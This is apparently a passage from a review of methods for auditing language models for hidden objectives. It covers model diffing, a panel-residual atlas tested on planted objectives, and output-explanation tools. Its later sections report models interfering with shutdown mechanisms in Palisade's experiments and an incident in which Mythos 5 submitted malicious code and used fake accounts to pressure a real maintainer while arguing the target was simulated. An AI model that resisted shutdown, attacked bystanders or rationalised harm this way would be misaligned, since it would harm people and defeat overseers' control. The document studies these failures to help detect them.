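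### The evil twin game

*Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) turned model comparison into an auditing game. The machine learning conference ICML lists the paper for 2026 as *Differential Auditing for Undesired Behavior*. A red team prepared two similar models, one with an undesired behavior, and a blue team had to identify that model and say what was wrong with it. The red team also supplied hints. The game had six rounds, two with image classifiers and four with language models.

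| Undesired behavior | Access | What helped the blue team | Crosscoder result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls any image with a red triangle a truck | Weights | Slightly altered images | 9 of 15 pairs |
| Is easily fooled by altered images | Weights | Slightly altered images | Not reported |
| Uses private user data from hidden instructions | Chat only | Tricking the model into writing out its private notes | Not possible |
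| Claims that incurable diseases have cures | Weights | Extra modules in one model, stories about cancer | One ambiguous feature |
| Promotes Tide detergent | Weights | Questions about laundry, emojis | Too noisy to use |
| Has lost its knowledge of Harry Potter | Weights | Comparing predictions of book titles | Two related neurons |

The altered images came from a standard attack that changes each pixel slightly in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. Measuring the models' errors on these images identified the classifier with the red-triangle backdoor 82% of the time. After a hint that the poisoned training data contained too many trucks, the team looked only at trucks and got every pair right, but it never reconstructed the triangle. The crosscoder's score of 9 out of 15 is weak evidence, since guessing would do at least that well about 30% of the time. These classifiers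 had been trained separately from scratch, so their activations had little in common to subtract.

For the language models, targeted conversation worked better than comparing internals, but it usually depended on a hint. After the red team suggested asking for a story about cancer, the blue team noticed that one model gave cancer patients happy endings. Even then, the blue team did not discover that the model had learned to describe false cures.

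The extra modules in that round were an accident. The red team had fine-tuned only the harmful model with LoRA, a method that adds small modules to the network, so the two models could be told apart by their architecture. But LoRA adds these modules whatever the model is trained to do, so their presence is not evidence of harm. The blue team also knew that one model in each pair was harmful, whereas an auditor comparing two releases of a product knows only that they differ, and most of the differences will be intended.

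### Real training runs

According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on its own model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to track how behavior related to recognizing tests emerged during training. A developer can compare many versions saved during training to see when a change began, which narrows down the training data that could have caused it.

Another technique, logit diff amplification, exaggerates the difference while the model writes:

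amplified logit = logit_new + α · (logit_new − logit_old)

Suppose fine-tuning has raised the probability of a strange reply a hundredfold, from one in a million to one in 10,000. Setting α = 1 raises it by roughly another factor of 100, to about 1%, so the auditor can expect to see the reply within a few hundred samples. Kocher and colleagues point out that a rarer behavior may require an α so large that the text stops making sense.

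Jiralerspong and Bricken also compared finished models from different developers. In Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, they found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made the model willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. The feature appeared all five times they ran the analysis. But Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) acknowledges that one comparison can produce thousands of features exclusive to one model, of which only a few may matter, and that the researchers had not yet tried the method on frontier models. They suggest that the method might have caught the flattery in OpenAI's April 2025 update of GPT-4o, but did not test this.

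### What cancels in the subtraction

Anthropic recommends comparing a model with its predecessor when the predecessor is "trusted". As with the reference models for memorized text, the comparison does not reveal an objective that both models share.

Let g be the objective's contribution to the old model's activations and c·g its contribution to the new model's. The difference contains

c·g − g = (c − 1)·g

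so the share of the new model's signal variance that survives is ((c − 1)/c)². If the objective is equally strong in both models, nothing survives. If fine-tuning made it 10% stronger, 0.8% survives, and if fine-tuning doubled it, 25% does.

None of the experiments above tests this case, because the researchers always chose a reference that lacked the planted behavior. A simple, direct test would be to plant an objective, save a copy of the model, fine-tune the model further on harmless data and compare the result with the copy. Researchers could then repeat the test with training that strengthens the objective by known amounts.

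Kassem and colleagues provide indirect evidence about objectives that reuse what a model already has. They compared fine-tuned models with the originals, then used the directions they found to steer the originals. One original had correctly denied that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, but agreed when steered. Others began to give harmful advice. The researchers conclude that the direction for harmful behavior was already present in the originals but normally inactive. The steering results alone don't establish this, because strong enough steering might also introduce an idea that a model would not otherwise represent. In these cases, the comparison still found the directions because fine-tuning had made them much more active.

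An objective that applies an old concept in a new situation is harder to find. Minder and colleagues say that their crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that now activates on different texts. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* adds that an SAE trained only on the new model will tend to miss reused concepts, whereas a crosscoder may list them as new. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also lists attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a challenge in model diffing. If the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new way only in recipes, for example, that difference won't appear in any other kind of text. The auditor should therefore compare the models on text that resembles their actual use, in several languages and on many subjects.

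Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide an objective that grows slowly. If an objective becomes 10% stronger with each of eight releases, its strength more than doubles, but each comparison preserves only 0.8% of its variance. Comparing the last release with the version before all eight would preserve about 28%. Going back far enough always yields a reference without the objective, but the difference then also includes more of what the model has legitimately learned.

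## Searching for what a panel of other models does not explain

An earlier version of a model doesn't help when the objective predates every version the auditor has, or when the developer releases only the finished model. Wu and Che instead use four unrelated models from other developers as the reference. What those four can predict about a fifth model is the known component, which the auditor subtracts before searching the remainder. This subtraction is the central step of the method, and they tested it on models with planted objectives.

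### From four models to a residual

Wu and Che used chat versions of five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2. They built one shared dictionary from all of these except Mistral and another from all except Qwen, so that the omitted model could play the newcomer. They call such a dictionary a reference feature atlas. The method has four steps:

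1. Train the atlas. The four panel models read the same web text. An encoder E turns their activations into a single list z of 65,536 features, most of them zero, and each model i has its own decoder D that turns the list back into that model's activations:

   z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

   ĥᵢ = Dᵢ z

   Training minimizes the sum of the four models' FVU. The result is a crosscoder for four models instead of two.

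2. Attach the new model. The atlas stays fixed. The new model and the panel read the same text, and the auditor fits one linear decoder for the newcomer:

   ĥ_new = D_new z

3. Subtract the prediction:

   r = h_new − D_new z

4. Train a second, smaller SAE on r and read its features.

The encoder never receives the new model's activations. D_new z is therefore a prediction of the new model's activations from the way four other models process the same words. (The models split text into tokens differently, so Wu and Che match tokens by the characters they cover.)

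The auditor interprets the atlas features once and can reuse the descriptions for every later model. The lengths of the decoder vectors also show how strongly each model uses each feature, so the auditor can look up which panel models share a given feature.

### Fitting the decoder on neutral text

For the planted objectives, Wu and Che fitted D_new only on neutral text, which keeps the decoder from learning to explain the objective. Suppose the activation is a single number, u is an atlas feature for desserts, and g is a planted objective to promote a brand of mousse. The new model's activation is 2u + 3g. In neutral text g is zero, so the decoder learns that each unit of u contributes 2. In an answer that promotes the mousse, u and g are both 1, so the activation is 5. Subtracting the decoder's prediction of 2 leaves 3, the objective's entire contribution.

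Fitting the decoder on the promotional answers, where u and g always occur together, would have given a coefficient of 5 and a residual of zero. If u and g overlapped only partly, the loss would follow the 1 − r² rule. Neutral text, like the padding responses in the flattery example, lets the auditor estimate the known effect while the hidden one is absent.

However, the objective has to be absent. Narrow fine-tuning can shift a model's activations even on unrelated text. Subtracting the activations' average on neutral text, an option Wu and Che suggest, removes a constant shift of this kind before the search begins.

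The protection also makes the residual harder to interpret, because the residual contains both what the panel lacks and what the neutral text happened to omit. For Mistral, the neutral text was 300 documents with 52,622 matched tokens, fewer tokens than the atlas has features. Wu and Che used ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients and so gives a decoder vector of zero to any feature that never fires in those documents. The method then subtracts nothing when that feature fires later. For example, all four panel models might share a feature for ancient astronomy. If no neutral document mentions the subject, the feature's effect will remain in the residual whenever the new model discusses it.

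### Three planted objectives

Wu and Che used LoRA to plant three objectives separately in Mistral and in Qwen: promoting a fictional dessert brand called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles, and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each altered model pursued its objective in every answer to the audit prompts and in no answer to the matched control prompts. Wu and Che don't mention training the models to conceal their objectives.

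They collected residuals from the full transcripts, trained a residual SAE for each objective, and ranked its features by how much more active they were in the audit transcripts than in the controls. The top feature in the dessert audit fired on phrases such as "Consider Lunaria Mousse". On Mistral, they compared the method with an ordinary SAE of the altered model and with a crosscoder that paired the altered model with Llama.

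| Method | Training for each new model | Average rank of the best objective feature | Median activity ratio, audit to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas and residual SAE | 52,622 neutral tokens and 360 transcripts | 1 | 8.5 |
| Ordinary SAE | 400 million tokens | 12 | 9.7 |
| Crosscoder with Llama | 400 million tokens | 9 | 10.7 |

The atlas result covers six runs, three on each model, and the average rank was 1 in all of them. Wu and Che ran the other two methods only on Mistral, three times each, and the ranks varied considerably (standard deviations of 6 and 5). The gap also matters less in practice than it may appear to, because the ordinary SAE had 4,096 features. A rank of 12 is in the top 0.3%, and an auditor who read the first 20 features would usually reach it.

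They then tested whether the features affected behavior by combining the six highest-ranked ones into one direction and steering the models along it, with strength α, at every step while the models wrote. Averaged over the three objectives and both models, the share of answers that pursued the objective fell from 100% without steering to 58.8% at α = −14, 5% at −15 and zero at −16. Steering only while the models read the prompt left the share at 100%, even at α = −64.

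The control answers stayed at zero throughout, but because they started there, they could only show whether steering created the objective, not whether it damaged the answers. A model that had stopped making sense would also have stopped recommending mousse, and Wu and Che warn that the intervention can make answers generic. They report no comparison with a random direction of the same size, which would help show whether steering acted on the objective specifically or damaged the answers in general.

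Wu and Che conclude that the mechanism operates during writing because prompt-only steering failed. It could also have failed because the features mainly represent what the model is writing about. They came from transcripts in which the model was already writing about the mousse, and the strongest ones fired on the brand's name. Suppressing a model's representation of a name should make it write the name less often, whatever its reason for writing it. The steering result is therefore good evidence that the features help produce the promotion, but weak evidence that they contain the goal behind it.

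### Did the subtraction cause the gain?

Wu and Che attribute the better ranking to the subtraction. They say it removes wording and chat formatting that all the models share, which would otherwise take up dictionary entries that could represent the objective. This is plausible, but their experiment changed two things at once.

| | SAE trained on the audit transcripts | SAE trained on 400 million tokens |
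|---|---|---|
| Panel's prediction subtracted | Rank 1 | Not tested |
| Nothing subtracted | Not tested | Rank 12 |

The residual SAE for the dessert objective in Mistral was trained on 17,056 token positions, more than half of them from the audit transcripts. It had 4,096 features, about one for every four positions, so it was likely to learn a separate feature for Lunaria Mousse. The ordinary SAE was trained on over 20,000 times as many tokens, presumably of general text, in which a fictional brand would hardly ever appear. An SAE trained on the same transcripts without any subtraction might also have ranked the objective first.

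*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) also found that the training text matters a great deal. It compared SAEs trained on clinical text with SAEs trained on a broad collection. On clinical text, the broad SAEs left behind more structure that a linear method could predict, while the specialized SAEs captured much of it.

Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025) come closer to the missing comparison in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*. They trained a second SAE on what a general SAE failed to reconstruct in United Nations debates, which raised the share of variance explained from about 69% to 77.4%. Continuing to train the original SAE on the debates, with no subtraction, raised it to 85%. However, the retrained SAE explained only 51.5% of the variance in general text, down from 71.9%, whereas adding the second SAE did almost no harm there. The second SAE's features also overlapped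 less with the original features than those produced by other methods. In this experiment, subtraction preserved performance on general text and reduced duplication, but it was not necessary for learning the new material. The study measured reconstruction, and subtraction may affect a hidden objective's rank differently.

The atlas features had a slightly lower median activity ratio than both alternatives, so the ratios don't support the subtraction either. If it had removed competing material from the features, one might expect them to separate audit transcripts from controls more sharply. The ranking may still have improved because fewer unrelated features scored highly, but we can't tell from the ratios of six selected features.

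The crosscoder could have been a stronger competitor. It compared the altered Mistral with Llama, so the objective was mixed in with every ordinary difference between the two models. Comparing the altered Mistral with the original would have removed most of those differences. Comparisons with the original model worked for Kassem and colleagues in all ten of their models. But an auditor of a real model may not have the original, and the atlas does not require it.

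All three methods in Wu and Che's comparison received prompts that already elicited the objective. The ranking compares answers that show the behavior with answers that don't, so someone has to know which are which. Anyone who read the audit transcripts would have noticed the mousse. A list of words more common in the audit answers than in the controls would probably have begun with "Lunaria", but Wu and Che report no such baseline. The plain-language method of Kempf and colleagues would be another simple baseline. A harder test would mix a few promotional answers into thousands of ordinary ones without labeling any of them.

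Another useful control would be to run the unaltered Mistral on the transcripts that the altered one generated. If the unaltered model's residuals also produced a leading feature for Lunaria Mousse, the text of the transcripts would be enough to explain the feature without the planted objective.

The atlas saves compute whether or not the subtraction improves the ranking. It was trained once, on 150 million tokens, and attaching a new model then requires one linear fit and a small SAE.

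### How much the panel leaves unexplained

Wu and Che report two very different figures for how well the panel predicts Mistral. In their main evaluation, the held-out Mistral has an FVU of 0.59. In the audit of planted objectives, the decoder for the altered Mistral reaches an FVU of 0.117 on neutral text it was not fitted on. The small fine-tuning module used to alter Mistral should not lower the FVU fivefold.

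The most likely explanation is that the two figures measure different things. Wu and Che label the first one "per-dimension", which suggests that every number in the activation counts equally. Their formula for training pools the variance of all the numbers, so a few very large ones can dominate it. The dominant direction that Delisle and Tan removed held at least 70% of the variance in the middle layers of their models, which did not include Mistral. If such a direction held a share w of Mistral's variance and the atlas reproduced it almost exactly, then

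0.117 ≈ (1 − w) × 0.59

which gives w ≈ 0.80, well within that range.

The panel models show a similar discrepancy. The summed FVU of the four models in Mistral's atlas fell to 0.60 during training, an average of 0.15, but their average in the main evaluation is 0.41. The discrepancy is therefore unlikely to be specific to the altered Mistral.

But Wu and Che also say that the dimensions with abnormally large values are the hardest to reconstruct, and this explanation works only if they are easy to reconstruct. The choice of tokens could matter too. Delisle and Tan found that in Llama 3.1, the dominant direction's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% when they left out the first token of each text. The two evaluations of Mistral also used different documents and different versions of the model. The published figures can't settle this, but computing both measures on the same model and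 texts would.

Whichever measure is right, the residual contains more than variation absent from the panel, because the atlas also fails to reproduce much of the variation in the panel's own models.

| Model | FVU as a panel member | FVU when held out |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Qwen | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Even if each model had been on the panel, the atlas would have left about 60% as much of Mistral's variance unexplained as it does now, and over 70% as much of Qwen's. Wu and Che call the residual features "panel-uncovered by construction", which is true only in the sense that the atlas did not reconstruct them. As with any SAE, part of the residual comes from the dictionary's shortcomings. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) counts features the dictionary has not yet learned among these, and here such a feature could be a concept that all four panel models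 share.

### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also used the atlas without planting anything. Replacing Qwen's activations with the panel's prediction changed Qwen's next-word predictions about seven times as much as it did when Qwen was on the panel (a KL divergence of 1.25 versus 0.18). To find what the panel's prediction missed, they trained a residual SAE on neutral web text and ranked its features by their activity in 96 transcripts about politics and 96 about neutral institutional subjects.

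For Qwen, the leading features concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, election irregularities, and arguments that put law and order before individual rights. Mistral also had political features in its residual, which concerned denying protest permits, presenting surveillance as a response to terrorism, and describing sanctions as diplomatic pressure. Since both models have a political cluster in the residual, only the content of Qwen's cluster is specific to it.

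Steering against Qwen's cluster reduced refusals on politically sensitive questions from 100% to 64%, and the share of answers on social issues that used a law-and-order framing from 100% to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather did not change noticeably. These controls make it less likely that steering damaged the model in general, but they can't show whether the direction concerns this particular framing or politics as a whole. An automated rubric scored the answers, and each figure came from 1,000 answers to only 20 prompts, chosen because Qwen showed the behavior on them every time. Wu and Che found no political prompts on which Qwen didn't show the behavior.

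They describe the finding as relative to the panel, which consisted of four models they call Western-trained. A panel that included a model closer to Qwen might have predicted the same framing, which would have removed the cluster from the residual. The finding does not show that Qwen has a hidden political objective, or that its framing is further from neutral than the panel's.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's results illustrate this dependence. The comparison that revealed the Chinese Communist Party feature in a later Qwen model also revealed an American exceptionalism feature found only in Llama. Strengthening that feature made Llama assert American superiority, though the feature appeared in only four of five runs. An auditor would investigate a different model depending on which of the two they treated as normal. They add that a feature exclusive to one model has no close linear counterpart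 in the other, though the other model may still have learned the concept.

### Whatever the panel shares counts as normal

The method's main limit follows from how it defines the known component. In Wu and Che's words, "mechanisms shared by all panel members become normal under that panel". If every panel model flatters its users, the atlas will contain features for flattery, and the neutral text will probably activate some of them. The decoder will then predict part of the new model's flattery, and the subtraction will remove it.

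A mechanism may enter the atlas even if only one panel model has it. The atlas gains a feature whenever that feature reduces the total error enough, and a large reduction for one model can suffice. The new model's decoder can then use the feature like any other. Adding models to the panel therefore removes more harmless material but also makes it more likely that one of them shares the hidden objective. The auditor can reduce this risk by checking which panel models use a feature, or by repeating the search with each panel model left out in turn.

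In another experiment, Wu and Che found atlas features associated with refusing harmful requests and strengthened them in the held-out models. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. This suggests that the shared part can include features that carry over to new models well enough to change their behavior. An objective that works by refusing certain people or subjects could therefore operate largely through features that the subtraction removes.

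Choosing models from different developers helps less than expected. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or share a developer or an architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. A panel of the best available models may therefore share the most blind spots.

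Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured what diversity is worth. They had pairs of models, drawn from 15, judge the same true and false claims. If the two models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Two models with error rates of 10% would both accept 1% of false claims if they were independent. Gorbett and colleagues used one type of simple classifier to read models' judgments from their activations, and found average correlations of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. With 10% error rates, those correlations would raise the share of false claims that both models accept to 4.2% and 3.3%. The measured shares were 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for mixed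 pairs. With another type of classifier, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs (8.9% against 8.4%).

Reading activations instead of answers did not make the errors more independent either. It reduced the share of false claims that both models accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%, but only because the classifiers were more accurate. These errors are mistaken beliefs rather than hidden objectives, and nobody has measured how often models from different developers share hidden objectives. Still, an auditor should not assume that models from four developers provide four independent standards of normal behavior.

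### Does reconstructing an activation explain it?

The atlas treats the part of an activation that the panel can reconstruct as explained. Natural language autoencoders raise the same issue more visibly, because their reconstructions pass through ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description. The training rewards the pair for a small error:

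error = ‖h − rebuilt h‖²

Their autoencoders recover 60–80% of the variance. This formula does not require the description to be true or even readable. Training starts from summaries of the text, and a penalty for drifting too far from them keeps the descriptions in fluent English. As reconstruction improved, the rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a description can identify an activation without explaining what the activation does. In the paper's example, a description says that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The second copy may need only the part about the words to rebuild the activation, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without affecting the score. To test that claim, a researcher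 has to change the activation and see whether the model's behavior changes as predicted.

Experiments support the distinction. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, replaced specific claims in such descriptions with false alternatives. This made the reconstruction noticeably worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the descriptions as a whole reconstructed well. The 2% is a lower bound, because in a control where a topic was known to be present, the method detected it only 28% of the time. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that longer training kept improving reconstruction but made the descriptions worse at revealing how a model had solved a math problem.

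The descriptions can still provide good leads. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave them to automated auditors of the model from the 2025 auditing game, which could then find the cause of its behavior without the training data. Šekrst and Geld object that such leads are hardest to check for concealed objectives, where a real model comes with no known answer. That is true of the motive, but an auditor can still intervene on the activation to test whether it influences the behavior.

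An atlas prediction contains no English sentences that could be false, but an auditor who calls the predicted part ordinary is making a claim that could be. Wu and Che's results show that the size of the unexplained part is a poor guide to its importance. The atlas leaves 59% of the held-out Mistral's variance unexplained and 38% of OLMo 2's, yet substituting the reconstruction changes the two models' predictions by almost the same amount (KL divergences of 0.43 and 0.44).

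The panel also makes its predictions from text the new model has already written. Once "chocolate" appears in a recipe for onion soup, any competent model will represent chocolate at that point, so the panel can predict the new model's activation without sharing whatever led it to write the word earlier. Activations can contain plans for later words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions of a model's activations at the end of a couplet's first line already mentioned "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. An auditor with an atlas could therefore look just before "chocolate" appears, where the four other models should predict the new model's activations less well because nothing in the text suggests chocolate yet.

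## Ruling out ordinary causes before inferring a motive

An auditor who can observe only a model's behavior can't subtract anything from its activations, but can still test an ordinary explanation by changing the situation it depends on. If a model disobeyed because its instructions were unclear, it should obey once the auditor clarifies them. Any misbehavior that remains after the change is the residual. Researchers have used this method in a dispute about models that avoided shutdown and in an investigation of a model that attacked a real software project during a test.

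### The shutdown experiments

In 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of AI agents, gave models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), the models learned partway through that requesting the next question would run a script that shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later questions. Several leading models sometimes did so by interfering with the shutdown mechanism.

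These models may have resisted shutdown because their instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown conflicted, and it was unclear which took priority. This is a more ordinary explanation than self-preservation. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, tested it on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reasoning Gemini wrote out during the task suggested a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When the researchers stated in the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority, Gemini stopped resisting.

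Palisade had also tried clearer instructions, as *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* reports. In one version, Palisade asked the model to allow the shutdown even if the task was unfinished. A stronger version said that the model must allow it, and the strongest added, "This should take priority over literally any other instruction." Resistance became less common, but OpenAI's reasoning models still often resisted shutdown.

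The two results are compatible because they concern different models. Unclear priorities were enough to explain what Gemini did, but they can't fully explain why a model would resist shutdown even after being told that shutdown takes priority over everything else.

Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. The models differed substantially, and how often they resisted depended on the strength, clarity and location of the instruction to allow shutdown. They were less likely to obey it when it was in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This counts against the ambiguity explanation, since developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority. If the models had only been unsure which instruction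 ranked higher, moving the shutdown instruction to the system prompt should have made them obey it more often.

Researchers on both sides have since agreed that the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, rather than a general motive to survive. They still disagree about how much the experiments show. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* separates the claim that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will resist when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's trials directly support only the first claim. The paper suggests that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could even count as evidence against widespread resistance.

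### What a clearer instruction can hide

Telling the model that shutdown comes first removes the ambiguity, but it also gives the model a strong order. That order could suppress a weak motive for self-preservation along with the confusion, so the auditor would see resistance fall to zero whether the model had such a motive or was only confused.

A simple model of the decision shows the problem. Let t be the pull of the unfinished task, s the pull of self-preservation and c the force of the instruction to allow the shutdown. The AI system resists when

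t + s > c

Suppose system A's only goal is the task (t = 2, s = 0), while system B's main goal is its own survival (t = 0.5, s = 1.5). An unclear instruction has a force of 1, and a clear one has a force of 5.

| Situation | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Task unfinished, unclear instruction | Resists (2 > 1) | Resists (2 > 1) |
| Task unfinished, clear instruction | Complies (2 < 5) | Complies (2 < 5) |
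| Another system will finish the task, unclear instruction | Complies (0 < 1) | Resists (1.5 > 1) |
| The shutdown ends the task but not the system, unclear instruction | Resists (2 > 1) | Complies (0.5 < 1) |

The first two rows are the original experiment and the version with clarified priorities. Both systems behave identically in these rows, so repeating them would not tell the auditor which system was being tested. The last two rows distinguish the systems because they keep the instruction the same and change what the shutdown threatens. Resistance that persists when another system will finish the work is evidence for self-preservation. If resistance disappears in that case but returns when only the task is at risk, a drive to complete tasks is enough to explain the behavior.

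This changes one cause without changing the other, as padding the responses does in the flattery example. It works only if the model believes the scenario, because a model that doubts anyone will finish its work still has a reason to resist for the sake of the task.

### An attack on a real software project

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the second case began on July 28, 2026, when staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, detected unusual data transfers during a routine cybersecurity test. Some of the AI agents under test had taken sustained action against real people and organizations.

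The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and disabled some safety filters. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

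In the most severe run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to its targets as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. An obvious ordinary explanation is that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this mistake explained the attack.

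### Replaying the attack

On a long task, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited it to read as though the model had learned certain facts earlier, then let the model resume for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access responded to its actions, so the replays could not affect anyone. Separately, they gave the model the same summary and asked it direct questions about the maintainer.

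The team prepared 16 clarifications, including that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that it was not an authorized target, and that an attack would affect real people. They ran 25 replays with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to all 16. The table lists the ordinary explanations that their experiments address.

| Ordinary explanation | Test | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
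| The summary misleadingly described real people as simulated | Replace such wording in every replay | The attacks continued |
| The model lacked evidence that the maintainer was real and unrelated to the test | Add up to 16 clarifications | The attack rate did not fall, and all 25 replays with 16 clarifications continued the attack |
| Nobody had forbidden the attack | Add an explicit ban to the 16 clarifications | 3 of 25 replays continued the attack |
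| Events during the attack suggested a simulation | Have another model judge the evidence in 25 replays | Against a link to the exercise in 18, neutral in 6, in favor in 1 |
| The replays themselves looked fake | Search the model's reasoning for doubts about its tools' output | Doubts in 9% of replays |
| The incident was a rare accident | Run 100 new simulated scenarios | Attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs |

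Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person, but it still attacked when it resumed the task with the same information.

This is strong evidence that a simple mistake about who the target was didn't cause the attack. If it had, correcting the mistake should have made the attack less common. A more complicated version of this explanation is still possible, because a model may make a judgment when asked directly that it doesn't make while working. The models' written reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in only 11–57% of the replays in which they attacked, depending on the model. But inattention can't explain the attacks that followed such reasoning.

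Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked, even though they had answered that an attack would cause harm when given similar information. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all from Anthropic: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

### What the explicit ban changed

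The ban had a much larger effect than the facts did. With 25 replays in each group, the true attack rate is probably at least 86% without the ban and between 3% and 31% with it, so chance can't explain the drop. Most of these attacks therefore depended on the absence of a direct order forbidding them.

Ruling out a hidden objective in favor of this ordinary cause would not make the model safe to deploy. It would still attack a bystander unless someone specifically forbade it, even when its notes already recorded that the bystander was real and not an authorized target.

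The ban is also hard to interpret, for the same reason as the clarified shutdown instruction. It may have corrected a misunderstanding about the limits of the task, or it may have overridden a motive that was still present. The 16 clarifications are more informative because they mostly supplied facts, which should correct a misunderstanding without adding much force to the instructions.

The three attacks that happened despite the ban could also have an ordinary cause. The edited summary contradicted itself because it still listed steps of the attack among the things to do next, and in one of the three replays the model addressed the contradiction in its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues also point out that such a ban would usually appear in the system prompt or the user's message. An auditor could delete the old plan, put the ban in the user's message and see whether any attacks still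 happen.

The replays also began late, when Mythos 5 had already chosen its target and prepared the attack. They show that new facts did not stop an attack in progress, but not whether those facts would have prevented one. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two investigations, recognizing harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun. The 100 new scenarios are therefore useful because they began with a summary of failed attempts at the task, and the model had to decide whether to turn to outsiders.

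Another possible cause is a fault in the original tasks. Some instructions prohibited access to the network that the intended solution required. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with this fault. The prohibition might explain why a model looks for another route, but not why it settles on a stranger's project. Järviniemi and colleagues don't report a replay with the fault corrected, so we don't know how much the fault contributed.

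### Testing for motivated reasoning

After these tests, Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it tended to reach whatever conclusion made its current approach to the task acceptable. The suspected motive is to complete the task. Anthropic had already blamed motivated reasoning, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and a failure of operational security in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

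The evidence comes mainly from Mythos 5's arguments that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers listed 15 kinds of argument that they judged clearly invalid. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file in the project written for an AI coding assistant. Many human developers use such assistants, so the file's presence doesn't show whether the maintainer was a person or a simulation. In 12% of its answers, the model treated the year 2026 as a sign of a simulation, although it really was 2026.

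Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable Anthropic models, so a lack of general ability is an unlikely cause. All the invalid arguments supported the convenient conclusion, and they became more frequent as the attack went on, even though most of what the model observed was evidence against that conclusion.

The one-sidedness is weaker evidence than it may seem. The maintainer really was a person, so an argument for that conclusion would less often look clearly invalid. A more ordinary bias could also produce this pattern. Mythos 5 may have learned from training on many artificial tasks that nearly everything it encounters is artificial, in which case it would call the maintainer simulated whether or not this was convenient.

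We can distinguish a general bias toward seeing situations as simulated from motivated reasoning by changing which answer is convenient for the model. Suppose a model can finish a task only with a real customer's approval, and there is good evidence that the customer's account is a test account. A model with the general bias should recognize the account as artificial, while a model engaged in motivated reasoning should find reasons to treat the customer as real. If the model's errors change to favor whichever answer is convenient, the case for motivated reasoning becomes much stronger.

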